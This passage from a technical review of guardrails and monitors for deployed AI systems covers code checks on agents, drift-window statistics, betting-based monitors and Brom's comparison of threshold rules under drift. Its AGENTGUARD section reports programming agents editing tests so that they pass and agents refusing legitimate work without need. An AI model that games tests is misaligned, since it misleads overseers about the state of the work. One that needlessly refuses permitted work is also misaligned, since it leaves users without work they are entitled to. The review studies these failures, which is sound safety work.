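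A check in code is also only as reliable as its inputs. The airline guardrail verifies who owns a ticket by comparing the owner in the database with a user ID that the agent supplies. If the agent copied that ID from the ticket, the check would pass no matter who asked for the cancellation. Taking the ID from the customer's login would prevent this.

The results may also not fully carry over to real use. A language model wrote the medical requirements with the help of an automated hazard analysis, so they may differ from what a hospital would demand. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical checks that code could in principle enforce, because writing them takes medical expertise, such as knowing the right dosage units for each drug.

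### Rules learned from past failures

A team that doesn't know which rules it needs can derive them from past failures. In *AGENTGUARD*, Dai and Wang (2026) derived rules for programming agents from 461 records of failed or improper behaviour, then merged duplicates, which left 15 rules. Each rule names a situation, an action to avoid, exceptions and a safer alternative. For example, if a test reveals a bug and the task is to fix the bug, the agent must not change the test to make it pass, unless the user asked it to correct the test.

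Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 new tasks. Each task contained one step, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file, designed to provoke bad behaviour. Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without them.

| Share of 300 runs | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Improper action at some point | 69.0% | 26.7% |
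| Provocation handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Legitimate work refused or abandoned without need | 0% | 19.3% |
| Everything done correctly | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The rules prevented improper actions in a net 127 runs and led to needless refusals in 58. On these tasks, they are worth having unless a needless refusal is more than about 2.2 times as bad as an improper action. Ordinary tasks rarely contain a deliberate provocation, so the rules would prevent fewer improper actions there. The test doesn't show how often they would cause refusals on such tasks.

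The agent can ignore these rules because, unlike the checks of Hong and colleagues, they are only instructions it reads before acting. In 36 of the 100 tasks, at least one run with the rules still went wrong. The three reviewers could see which runs included the rules, which may have influenced their verdicts. Dai and Wang did not try a handwritten list of rules or a general request to be careful, so the improvement is evidence that specific instructions help, but not that a team has to learn them from failures. A team could turn some of the 15 rules into code, for instance by denying the agent permission to edit tests unless the task calls for it.

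### Which harms need judgement?

A check in code works if the harm depends on facts that a program can look up, such as whether a flight has departed or whether the user has confirmed a payment. It can also handle some combinations of actions. For the agent that could leak data by reading a customer database and then sending an email, a check that tracks the data can block only the emails that contain it.

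Hong and colleagues found four kinds of requirement that code could not enforce. The first concerns tone, such as staying neutral in a medical conversation. The second forbids the agent to make things up, and the third sets the order of steps in a conversation. The fourth depends on common sense. For example, an airline agent must not offer compensation "unless the user explicitly asks for it", but customers can ask in countless ways.

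A team can sometimes rewrite such a requirement so that code can enforce it. The airline could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This rule is easy to check, but it turns away customers who ask in other words.

Written requirements are also rare for the agents with the widest range of actions. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 sets of safety and security tests for agents. None of the 55 sets for general-purpose agents came with a list of checkable rules for the agent's behaviour as a whole. An estimate of harm would be most useful for these agents, but with them it is also hardest to be confident that the candidate theories include the true one.

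The two approaches can be combined by running the code checks first and applying the estimate only to actions that pass them. The estimate can then block more actions but can't allow one that a check has blocked, so its mistakes don't weaken the checks. For the airline's compensation rule, the theories would be different readings of "explicitly asks", and the credible-set rule would block an offer if any plausible reading made it improper. To narrow down the readings, the airline would need its own staff to judge a sample of real conversations, because without their verdicts the posterior would be the same as the designer's prior.

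## How can a rule follow a changing environment with few labels?

Audit labels reflect conditions at the time someone checked the outputs. If the airline's customers start asking for compensation in new ways, last spring's labels may make the guardrail less accurate, but discarding them leaves the airline with fewer labels to learn from. A monitor for a changing system therefore needs a rule for how long to keep using old labels.

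### The best window

Suppose an operator estimates the error rate as the average of the last w audit labels, while the true rate p rises steadily by d per label. Chance gives this average a variance of p(1 − p)/w. The labels are also w/2 steps old on average, so the estimate lags behind the current rate by dw/2. The expected squared error is

p(1 − p)/w + (dw/2)².

A longer window reduces the first term and increases the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best window:

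w³ = 2p(1 − p)/d².

If p is near 5 percent and rises by 1 percentage point per 1,000 labels, the best window is about 980 labels, and the estimate is typically off by 0.85 points. If p rises ten times faster, the best window is about 210 labels, and the estimate is typically off by 1.8 points.

A window that is too long is worse than one that is too short. Using the 210-label window during the slow rise increases the typical miss from 0.85 to 1.5 points. Using the 980-label window during the fast rise increases it from 1.8 to about 5 points, nearly all of which comes from underestimating the error rate.

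Extra labels help less in a changing environment than in a stable one. Doubling the audit rate halves the rise in the error rate between labels, but it reduces the typical miss by only about a fifth. Halving the miss takes eight times as many labels, compared with four times in a stable environment.

Late labels add a lag that no choice of window can remove. If verdicts arrive 1,000 labels late during the slow rise, the best window shrinks to about 600 labels and the typical miss grows to 1.6 points. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tested an alarm that fires when a classifier's precision drops by more than 5 percent. The alarm fired soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but never fired when they were a month late. However, the simulation covered only about 33 days, so hardly any labels from the decline had arrived by the end.

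A team with late labels also has to keep its data windows separate. In a worked example in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), labels arrive 800 observations late, and a detector estimates that drift began at observation 9,500. The reference window for normal performance ends 200 observations earlier, at 9,300, in case the drift began sooner than estimated. By observation 12,189, the system has received 2,690 inputs since the estimated start, but only 1,890 of them have labels for retraining.

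The formula assumes a steady rise, and nobody knows d in advance. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) notes that most drift detectors leave the window size to the user. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes detectors that adjust it themselves, such as ADWIN, which keep adding observations until they detect a drift. ADWIN then drops the older part of the window. This works well for sudden jumps, but a slow rise can go unnoticed for a long time. At a rise of 1 point per 1,000 labels, a test that requires a gap of two standard errors between the halves of the window would let the window grow to about 3,100 labels, three times the best length.

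Another option is to combine models trained on windows of different lengths. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) tested training windows of 100 to 2,000 observations for an anomaly detector. After a drift, the model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest, but eventually performed better. The final design combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 observations.

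### Letting old evidence fade

A discount factor λ reduces a label's weight gradually, whereas a window gives the label full weight until it drops out. The monitor stores the numbers of errors and labels, multiplies both by λ at the end of each period, and adds the new counts. The weights of all past periods sum to 1/(1 − λ), so a factor of 0.9 per week keeps evidence equivalent to about ten weeks at full weight. The factor of 0.94 per day that Haldane and Madouros used for share prices keeps the equivalent of about 17 days.

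Suppose a system gets 100 labels a week and has a 2 percent error rate for a year, then a 6 percent rate for four weeks. The average over all labels is then only 2.3 percent, while the discounted estimate with a factor of 0.9 is 3.4 percent.

A discounted average has the same noise and the same lag behind a steady rise as a window of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) periods. This window is about twice as large as the amount of evidence the discounted average keeps, because the average also gives some weight to much older labels. Matching the 980-label window requires a factor of about 0.998 per label.

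Fading counts can also lose the evidence of rare events, as happened to the banks' default estimates after five quiet years. The designer can prevent this by letting the counts fade towards a prior instead of towards zero. Recurring changes are harder to handle. A monitor with a ten-week memory retains almost nothing from last winter's flu season when the next one arrives, so a comparison with the same weeks of the previous year would work better.

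### Modelling how the environment moves

A Bayesian change-point model learns how much past data to use. For each possible date of the last change, it estimates the error rate from the labels collected since then. Each new label raises the probability of the dates whose estimates predicted it well. Like Shiryaev's rule, the model allows at every step for a change that has just happened, but it doesn't require the new error rate in advance and can handle more than one change.

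Suppose a long record shows an error rate of 2 percent, and the monitor collects 100 labels a week. The designer assumes a 5 percent chance each week that the rate changes, and gives the new rate a prior equivalent to seeing one error in 20 labels. After one week with six errors, the probability of a change rises to 21 percent and the estimated error rate to 2.8 percent. After a second week with six errors, the probability is 76 percent and the estimate is 5.0 percent.

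These results depend heavily on the designer's assumptions. If the designer had assumed changes were a tenth as likely, the probability after two weeks would be 23 percent instead of 76. If the designer had instead considered every new rate from 0 to 100 percent equally likely, it would be 34 percent, because most of the prior would be on rates far above 6 percent. As with CUSUM, a burst of related errors can look like a change.

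A dynamic model assumes that the error rate is always changing slightly. Each week it moves its estimate a fraction of the way toward the new audit figure. The best fraction depends on how much the rate moves compared with the sampling noise. In the earlier example, where an error rate near 5 percent moves at random by about 0.3 points a week and there are 100 labels a week, the best fraction is 0.13. The estimate then typically misses next week's rate by 0.84 points, compared with 0.94 for the eight-week average and 0.90 for the best fixed window, about 12 weeks.

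Correcting by 13 percent a week is the same as discounting by a factor of 0.87, so a plain discount factor can match the Bayesian model if the designer picks the right one. That is difficult with few labels, because successive audit figures differ by about 3.10 points with the weekly movement and 3.08 without it. The designer therefore needs a long record or has to assume a value. The model also adapts slowly to a sudden jump, taking five weeks to close half the gap.

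### Betting against "nothing has changed"

One family of error-controlled monitors, called e-detectors, needs no such assumptions about the change and treats monitoring as a betting game. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, adapt the game to text and images. The monitor bets imaginary money that the data have changed:

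1. Using only past observations, it chooses a score that should be higher after the change than before.
2. It scores the next observation and subtracts the average score of a calibration set, which is a sample from normal operation. The difference is the return r.
3. It adds one unit to its total M and multiplies the result by the payoff: new M = (1 + M) × (1 + br), where b is the size of the bet.
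4. It raises an alarm when M reaches a limit.

The total M follows the same recursion as the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, with the payoff in place of the likelihood ratio. Suppose the bet size is 0.5, as in the experiments, and an observation scores 0.8 against a calibration average of 0.3. The payoff is then 1.25. If every observation after the change had that payoff, M would rise from zero to above a limit of 300 in 19 observations.

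If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average, so M grows on average by only the one unit added at each step. M must be at least 300 when the alarm goes off, so the mean time to a false alarm is at least 300 observations. This holds even if the monitor keeps changing its score, provided it fixes the score before seeing the next observation and never uses the calibration set to choose it.

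The guarantee is exact only if the average score in normal operation is known. If that average is estimated from a calibration set, the guarantee holds in the limit as the set grows. In simulations with sets of 10 to 1,000 observations, Zhou and colleagues found that false alarms were at least as rare as guaranteed in every setting except a set of 10 with a target of 10,000 observations between false alarms. They used sets of 30 in their experiments.

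In one experiment, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance rose from 52 to 88 percent. Apart from a benchmark that knew the true shift, the monitor that detected the change fastest used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and it soon found the right question. A fixed monitor that looked for text similar to a description of the true shift was surprisingly slow. Monitors that learned what to look for also beat the fixed ones on most tests with bird photographs.

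Zhou and colleagues then tested the monitors on notes from an AI scribe, a system that drafts clinical notes for doctors to correct. The notes came from a rheumatology department, with 300 from the 60 days before a model update on 25 February 2026 and 190 from the 60 days after. Each observation was the set of edits a doctor made to a draft. All the adaptive monitors detected the update faster than the fixed ones. The fastest used embeddings, which are numerical representations of the text, either alone or with the language model's questions.

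The update had improved the scribe. Doctors removed redundant content less often, and many said the notes were better organised. An operator who responded to the alarm by rolling back the update would have restored the worse version. The language model's questions helped here because they showed what had changed, although they cost a median of about $14 per simulated stream.

The researchers built their streams by drawing notes at random from before and after the update, so the test had one sudden change and no gradual drift. Gradual drift matters because the guarantee covers only periods in which nothing changes. If the mix of patients shifts slightly every month, the monitor will eventually raise an alarm, and the alarm will count as correct.

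### A few labels and many predictions

An operator who wants to ignore harmless changes can monitor the error rate itself, but labels are scarce. A second model can easily judge thousands of outputs, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines the second model's judgments with the few labels, which are used to correct the model's bias.

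Suppose the judge flags 6 percent of 1,500 unlabelled outputs as errors. On 100 labelled outputs, people find eight errors and the judge flags five. The judge's rate is 3 points too low on the labelled sample, so the estimate is 6 + 3 = 9 percent. The monitor can also multiply all the judge's figures by a weight η, which it sets from recent data so that a poor judge has little effect on the estimate.

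The benefit depends on how closely the judge's verdicts correlate with the truth. With 15 unlabelled outputs per label and the best weight, a correlation of 0.7 makes each label as informative as about 1.85 labels used without the judge, while a correlation of 0.3 raises this to only 1.09. Adding the judge's verdicts also widens the range of values the estimate can take, which loosens the bounds used for the alarm. Zhang and colleagues show that a weak judge can therefore delay the alarm.

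The monitor calculates a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began and an upper bound on the normal rate. It raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a tolerance. The probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, no matter how the environment changes or how inaccurate the judge is. In most of the experiments, the limit was 25 percent for the whole run, which many operators would find too high.

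In an image test with one label and 15 unlabelled inputs per step, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 600. The monitor that combined labelled and unlabelled inputs raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with 800 for the monitor that used only labels. A monitor with no labels did not raise an alarm. In a test on a question-answering language model, the error rate passed the tolerated level at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. Alarms came earlier with a stronger judge, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with 509 with the weakest judge.

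These gains are modest. Part of the delay comes from monitoring the average error rate since the start. If a system runs well for 10,000 steps and its error rate then rises by twice the tolerance, the average takes another 10,000 steps to pass the tolerance, even with perfect labels.

Restarting the average limits this delay. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), a paper on comparing versions of a model, tests a confidence sequence, a range meant to contain the true value at every step. Under smooth drift, a range that restarted every 2,000 points missed the true value in 0.01 percent of windows, and one that never restarted missed it in 6.3 percent. Under sudden bursts, the figures were 6.5 and 15.6 percent, against a target of 5 percent. The comparison is biased towards restarting because the researchers scored the range that never restarted against a changing value, which its guarantee doesn't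 cover.

Restarting also weakens the guarantee, because the 5 percent limit on the chance of an error then applies to each window separately. Over 20 independent windows, the chance of at least one error could reach 64 percent.

### Monitoring without labels

When labels take months to arrive, an operator may have to rely on the inputs and the model's behaviour. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called D3M, which looks for inputs on which slightly different versions of the model would disagree.

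D3M trains the model with a Bayesian last layer, which gives a distribution over the model's output scores instead of one fixed set. To calibrate the monitor, it takes many samples of inputs from normal operation. For each sample, it draws many alternative sets of predictions and records the highest rate of disagreement with the model's main predictions. After deployment, it does the same with each batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if the highest rate is above, for example, the 90th percentile of the recorded rates. If the inputs haven't changed, about 10 percent of batches will cause a false alarm.

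The table shows how often D3M detected shifts that were known to make the model worse.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart patients from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
| A newly collected set of photographs | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 89% | 93% | 99% |

The results on heart patients varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points for batches of 50. Another method, Detectron, did better in most of these tests, but it requires the original training data and must fine-tune a model during monitoring.

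Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether D3M ignores harmless changes. They trained a model on hospital data from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days. The patient population changed over the following years, but the model's accuracy hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on adults aged 18 to 52 and then added patients of other ages, accuracy clearly fell and D3M detected the shift.

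Batch size matters for other label-free methods too. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained classifiers on one collection of aerial images and tested them on two others. One classifier's accuracy fell from 98 to 84 percent on one of the new collections. The researchers also used several statistical tests to compare windows of 16, 32 or 64 new images with the training data. Detection generally improved with larger windows. The Cramér–von Mises test, which compares cumulative distributions, detected the shift consistently even with 16 images, but a test based on the Hellinger distance needed more.

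Methods that judged each image separately were weaker, rating a shifted image as more unusual than an ordinary one in only 71 to 77 percent of comparisons. Almansour and Tonguz timed the computations but not the wait for a window to fill. That wait is still much shorter without labels, because a window of 64 inputs fills after 64 requests, while collecting 64 audit labels at a 5 percent audit rate takes 1,280 requests.

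Monitoring without labels is fast, but it can mislead because changed inputs and harm can occur separately. In the hospital data, the inputs changed and the model stayed accurate. Concept drift can cause harm while the inputs look the same, and D3M's theory explicitly excludes this kind of drift. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal.

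A label-free alarm is therefore better suited to triggering extra audits than to triggering a rollback. Suppose a monitor with a 10 percent false-alarm rate checks one batch a week, so it raises about five false alarms a year. After each alarm, the team audits 100 outputs and intervenes only if it finds six or more errors. At a normal error rate of 2 percent, this happens by chance in 1.6 percent of audits, so the team would intervene needlessly about once every 12 years. If the monitor has a 74 percent chance of detecting a harmful shift to a 6 percent error rate, the monitor and audit together have about a 41 percent chance of catching it in the first week, and another chance each week that the shift lasts. The team still needs some routine audits, because the monitor can't detect a change that doesn't affect the inputs.

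## Which rules kept an accuracy promise in a direct test under drift?

Earlier experiments tested methods for following a changing environment separately, each with its own task and measure of success. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026), a preprint of 28 October, compares nine rules on the same streams with the same costs. They include a Bayesian loop that decides when to retrain, retraining on a fixed schedule, and a threshold that Learn then Test resets in every window.

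The system under test is a text classifier that sorts requests to a voice assistant. It assigns a probability to each of five possible intents, such as deleting a list or asking about the weather, and picks the most probable one. If that probability reaches a threshold, the classifier decides alone, and otherwise a person reviews the request. The operator promises that at least 95 percent of the decisions the classifier makes alone will be correct. A higher threshold usually makes the promise easier to keep but sends more requests to people.

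### Setting the threshold on stable data

The obvious method, which Brom calls the point rule, is to label a calibration sample and pick the lowest threshold at which the classifier got 95 percent of its decisions right. The rule leaves no margin for chance, and measured accuracy is too high about as often as it is too low, so true accuracy should fall below 95 percent roughly half the time.

Learn then Test adds a margin to the point rule. If 300 calibration requests reach a candidate threshold, the point rule accepts up to 15 errors among them. Learn then Test allows only eight, because it accepts a threshold only if a classifier with a true accuracy of 95 percent would have had at most a 5 percent chance of making so few errors. It starts at the highest threshold, works down and stops at the first one that fails. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced the method. As *A Gentle Introduction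 to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, the guarantee holds however good or bad the model is. It requires new requests to come from the same distribution as the calibration sample.

The third method, the Beta rule, is Bayesian. It starts with a uniform prior over the classifier's accuracy at a threshold, and accepts the threshold if the posterior probability that accuracy exceeds 95 percent is at least 0.95. In the example it also allows eight errors, because the two calculations differ by only one imaginary correct answer. The larger difference is that the Beta rule checks every threshold and keeps the lowest one that passes, even if a higher one failed. This lets the classifier decide more requests, but makes it more likely that a bad threshold passes by luck.

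Brom compared the methods in 190 evaluations across different classifiers, languages, tasks and accuracy targets. The classifiers include Jev, which its vendor offers only through an API, and Laya, which anyone can download and retrain. In each evaluation, Brom treated a set of labelled requests as the whole population, drew thousands of calibration samples from it, and counted how often the chosen threshold fell short of the promised accuracy. A rule broke the promise if this happened clearly more than 5 percent of the time.

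| Classifier (evaluations) | Thresholds that fell short: point, Beta, Learn then Test | Requests decided alone per 1,000: point, Beta, Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|
| Jev (18) | 29.0%, 1.5%, 1.2% | 659, 494, 478 |
| Laya as released (82) | 47.7%, 2.7%, 1.0% | 277, 162, 89 |
| Laya trained on the task (90) | 32.1%, 2.4%, 1.7% | 737, 686, 652 |

The point rule broke the accuracy promise in 147 evaluations, while Learn then Test never broke it. The Beta rule kept the promise in 183 evaluations and broke it in one, for requests in Armenian, where 5.5 percent of its thresholds fell short. Its results in another six were too close to call. The Beta rule let the classifier decide more requests on average than Learn then Test did in 128 evaluations, and never fewer.

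These results are exploratory because Brom did not fix the comparison before seeing data. The point rule's failure has independent support. In two other 2026 studies cited in the preprint, one by Messoudi and Mansar and one by Jingwen Zhou and Mingzhe Wang, thresholds without a margin failed in about half of cases or more. The Beta rule's extra decisions are less certain. The gain was clear in four of the 24 comparisons that also allowed for chance in the choice of requests, and in none after correcting for the number of comparisons. Learn then Test had a perfect record partly because it left so few decisions to the classifier. When a rule finds no acceptable threshold, it sends every request to people, which counts as keeping the promise.

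The Beta rule met its accuracy promise in all 24 combinations with the uniform prior, but failed to meet it in five of them with the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice. The change in prior is small. The uniform prior is equivalent to having already seen one correct and one wrong answer, and the Jeffreys prior to half of each.

Both cautious rules also need a minimum number of labels. The Beta rule needs at least 58 calibration requests above the threshold, all classified correctly, for a 95 percent accuracy target, and at least 298 for 99 percent. With 250 labels and a 99 percent target, no classifier was allowed to decide any requests under either rule. The point rule still set thresholds, but accuracy fell below the target in 50 to 65 percent of trials.

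An operator could instead calculate the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews, using the formula for a single decision. If an error costs as much as ten reviews, the classifier should decide alone when its probability of being right exceeds 0.9. Jev's probabilities were fairly accurate on this task, and this threshold cost the equivalent of 0.248 reviews per request, close to the 0.234 for a threshold fitted to labels. One version of Laya was overconfident in Portuguese, and the same threshold cost the equivalent of 0.99 reviews per request with its raw scores and 0.79 with corrected scores.

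### When new requests differ from the calibration sample

Small differences between the calibration sample and later requests were enough to break the promise. Brom checked six of the thresholds on about 3,000 further requests per language from the same data set. Four checks confirmed the earlier results. In one of the other two, the classifier was 96.5 percent accurate instead of 97.5, and a promise of 99 percent failed in 30 percent of trials under Learn then Test and 41 percent under the Beta rule.

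Larger changes broke the promise more often. With a threshold calibrated on English requests, Jev kept its promise of 95 percent accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages. In English, Jev's own decisions were 96.2 percent accurate, 1.2 points above the promise. The promise held in every language where accuracy fell by 1.1 points or less and failed in all the others. Ordinary typing errors broke the promise in 9 of 12 tests for Jev and in 11 of 12 for a version of Laya trained on clean text. Brom describes both analyses as exploratory, although they were planned in advance.

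The list of options can also affect the result of a threshold rule. *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026) cites work by Munot in which threshold rules gave different results depending on how a model divided its probability among several valid options. For example, if two of five options are right and each gets a probability of 0.49, a rule with a threshold of 0.9 sends the request to a person, although either answer would do.

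### The drift test

The main experiment uses streams of 9,000 requests. At a random point between the 3,000th and the 5,000th, the stream changes in one of three ways, either suddenly or over the next 1,000 requests:

- **New topics.** Five of the 18 topics are missing from the training data and start to appear. If nobody intervenes, the accuracy of the classifier's own decisions falls by 6.0 points.
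- **New language.** The requests switch from Portuguese to English. Accuracy hardly changes (+0.1 points).
- **Swapped labels.** Two pairs of intents exchange labels, so the same request now has a different correct answer. Accuracy falls by 9.5 points.

The test uses 60 streams for each change and 30 control streams with no change. People label every request that the classifier passes on, plus a random 5 percent of those it decides alone. Each of these labels counts as a loss of one review, and each wrong decision by the classifier counts as a loss of ten.

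The Bayesian loop starts retraining when the audit labels give a probability of at least 0.99 that accuracy has fallen below 95 percent. It then compares the new model with the old one on recent labels and installs the new one only if it is probably better. Finally, it picks a new threshold with the Beta rule.

Calendar retraining updates the model every 3,000 requests and always installs the result. Recalibration groups requests by the classifier's confidence, estimates each group's accuracy from discounted counts, and lets the classifier decide only in groups with an estimate of at least 95 percent. Learn then Test per window picks a new threshold every 500 requests. Neither of these two rules retrains the model. The frozen system doesn't change.

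The table gives the number of reviews per request. A broken window is a block of 500 post-change requests in which the true accuracy of the classifier's own decisions is below 95 percent.

| Rule | Cost: new topics | Cost: new language | Cost: swapped labels | Cost: no change | Broken windows: new topics | Broken windows: new language | Broken windows: swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
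| Bayesian loop | 0.764 | 0.402 | 0.825 | 0.433 | 86% | 0% | 93% |
| Calendar retraining | 0.720 | 0.466 | 0.806 | 0.482 | 83% | 26% | 62% |
| Recalibration | 0.742 | 0.406 | 0.781 | 0.436 | 57% | 0% | 38% |
| Learn then Test per window | 0.668 | 0.413 | 0.773 | 0.442 | 37% | 0% | 21% |
| Frozen | 0.920 | 0.427 | 0.883 | 0.475 | 94% | 3% | 96% |

### The preregistered result

Before any pilot run, Brom registered a test of whether the loop is useful. The test compared the loop with whichever other rule did best in tuning on separate streams, which turned out to be calendar retraining. To pass, the loop had to have a clearly lower cost than calendar retraining under at least two of the three changes. The share of windows in which it broke the accuracy promise could be at most 2 percentage points higher, and it could not retrain more often when nothing had changed.

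The loop failed the test. Its cost per request was 0.044 higher than that of calendar retraining after new topics appeared (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.087) and 0.020 higher after labels were swapped (0.004 to 0.035). Its cost was lower, by 0.064, only after the harmless change of language. After the label swap, the share of windows that broke the accuracy promise was also 31 percentage points higher with the loop than with calendar retraining. On the control streams, the loop never retrained, while the calendar triggered three retrainings per stream.

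This comparison leaves out the effort of retraining. A second preregistered analysis counted each retraining as 50 reviews. The loop was then not detectably worse than the calendar after the two harmful changes, and its advantage on the other streams grew. Based on the averages, the loop would do better than the calendar after new topics if a retraining counted as more than about 190 reviews, and after swapped labels if it counted as more than about 100. Training this classifier on 4,000 labels takes 17 seconds of computing, but people may need far longer to test and approve a new version.

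The comparison also depends on how often harmful changes occur. On the control streams, the loop cost 0.049 less per request than calendar retraining, even when retraining was free. Calendar retraining is therefore cheaper overall only if more than about half of all 9,000-request stretches contain a change as harmful as the new topics, or more than about 70 percent contain one as harmful as the swapped labels.

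### Moving the threshold instead of retraining

The remaining comparisons are exploratory. Learn then Test per window had the lowest cost and the fewest broken windows after both harmful changes. Its cost per request was 0.096 lower than the loop's after new topics and 0.052 lower after swapped labels, and both differences were statistically clear. When the change was harmless or nothing changed, the two had no detectable difference in cost.

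Learn then Test achieved this by sending more requests to people. After new topics, it used 302 labels per 1,000 requests and made about 37 wrong decisions, while the loop used 110 labels and made about 65. After swapped labels, it used 572 labels and made about 20 wrong decisions, while the loop used 133 and made about 69. These error counts are calculated from each rule's total loss, which is its labels plus ten for each error. The extra reviews are worthwhile if an error counts as more than about seven reviews after new topics, or nine after swapped labels. The test used ten, so a modestly lower weight would have put the loop ahead. When an error counted as 100 reviews, Learn then Test per window had the lowest total loss of all nine rules on every type of stream.

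The rule's guarantee no longer applied, because under drift the next window's requests come from a different distribution than the labels. After new topics appeared, the accuracy promise failed in 37 percent of windows, while a guarantee at the nominal level would allow 5 percent. An operator who followed the tuning results would also have rejected this rule, because it came last there. The tuning streams had only 4,000 requests and an earlier change. Brom didn't test whether the shorter streams explain the reversal.

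Recalibration is itself a small Bayesian model, so the test did not simply compare Bayesian rules with other rules. It estimates a group's accuracy by Laplace's rule, (correct + 1) / (labels + 2), which is the mean of a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior. A group with 39 correct answers out of 40 gets an estimate of 95.2 percent, and the classifier decides alone. With 38 correct, the estimate is 92.9 percent and the group goes to people. Recalibration had a lower average cost than the full loop after both harmful changes and about the same cost elsewhere.

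Retraining can itself break an accuracy promise. After the harmless change of language, 26 percent of windows fell short of the promised accuracy under calendar retraining, compared with 3 percent with no intervention.

The loop did better against three standard drift detectors, each of which had a higher average cost than the loop on all four types of stream. These were DDM, which signals drift when the error rate rises well above its previous low, ADWIN, and Page–Hinkley, the form of CUSUM common in work on drift. All three monitored the same audit labels and triggered retraining. DDM retrained about twice per stream even when nothing had changed, while ADWIN never retrained after the labels were swapped. The ninth rule, adaptive conformal inference, keeps adjusting the threshold in response to errors, but it did barely better than the frozen system under the harmful changes.

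### Why the loop reacted late

The loop's first retraining came a median of 1,924 requests (roughly four windows) after the new topics appeared and 2,792 requests (roughly six windows) after the labels were swapped.

At an audit rate of 5 percent, the trigger gets about 25 labels per window. The many labels on escalated requests don't help, because those are the requests the classifier was unsure about, so their labels are weak evidence of its accuracy on the requests it decides itself. With 25 labels and no earlier evidence, the trigger needs at least four errors to reach a probability of 0.99. If accuracy has fallen to 90 percent, only about 24 percent of windows contain that many.

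Earlier windows with few errors raise the number of errors needed to trigger retraining. The loop's discount factor of 0.95 per window gives it a memory of up to 20 windows, or 10,000 requests, which is longer than the whole stream. After eight windows in which 3 percent of the audited decisions were wrong, the next window would need about 12 errors in 25 labels to trigger retraining at once. With fewer errors, retraining would not start until several bad windows had outweighed the good ones.

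Both settings came from tuning, and both were at the edge of the range that Brom allowed. Other settings might have done better, but a faster trigger would also cause more retraining when nothing is wrong.

### Which parts of the loop helped

To find the cause of the poor result, Brom replaced one part of the loop at a time and reran the same streams. Only the trigger proved useful. Replacing its posterior with a standard frequentist bound made the loop retrain less often and raised its cost by 0.046 after new topics and 0.012 after swapped labels. The bound leaves out the imaginary error in the uniform prior, so with 25 fresh labels it would need five errors to trigger retraining instead of four. A slightly lower alarm limit might have given the same benefit without a prior.

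The other parts made the loop worse. Judging each window without discounted evidence from earlier ones lowered the cost after new topics by 0.048, with 0.7 more retrainings per stream. Installing every retrained model lowered the cost by 0.019 after new topics and 0.008 after swapped labels, so the loop had been rejecting useful models when it compared new ones with old ones. Picking the threshold with Learn then Test instead of the Beta rule left the cost unchanged but reduced broken windows by 6 points after new topics and 22 after swapped labels.

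In a second, exploratory round, Brom tested changes to how the threshold is chosen. Choosing it on labels that the new model had not trained on cut broken windows by 9 points after new topics, but made no difference after swapped labels. Two other changes helped after swapped labels. Searching the thresholds from the top and stopping at the first failure, as Learn then Test does, cut broken windows by 22 points but used 124 more labels per 1,000 requests. Giving each audit label 20 times the weight of a label on an escalated request cut them by 18 points and used fewer labels than the top-down search. The weight was 20 because people check only one in 20 of the classifier's own decisions. Combining all three changes removed the benefit after swapped labels, possibly because too few labels remained for any threshold to pass, but Brom did not test this explanation.

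### Forgetting faster

Brom also tried a richer Bayesian model, which lets the accuracy of each confidence group change over time and can include trends and seasons. The simplest version, without trends or seasons, looked clearly better than recalibration. The share of broken windows fell from 57 to 28 percent after new topics and from 38 to 23 percent after swapped labels, at a slightly lower cost.

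However, the new model discounted old evidence by a factor of 0.80 per window, while recalibration used 0.90, the fastest setting in its tuning range. When Brom ran recalibration at 0.80, its share of broken windows fell to 26 and 22 percent, about the same as with the new model. The improvement had come from shortening the memory from the equivalent of ten windows to five. On streams without harmful change, the shorter memory raised the cost per request by 0.011 to 0.013 because it led to more reviews. This comparison was exploratory, although Brom wrote the analysis plan before the runs.

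The richer model had a better chance when the change was recurring. In one set of streams, the share of requests with typing errors rose and fell every 2,000 requests, and the model was given the length of this cycle. It broke the promise in 32 percent of windows, compared with 51 percent for recalibration at 0.90. Learn then Test per window, which used no information about the cycle, broke it in about 1 percent and also had the lowest cost. Its weakness is that it always follows the latest labels, but these were never far out of date because each cycle lasted four windows.

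### Other data and remaining doubts

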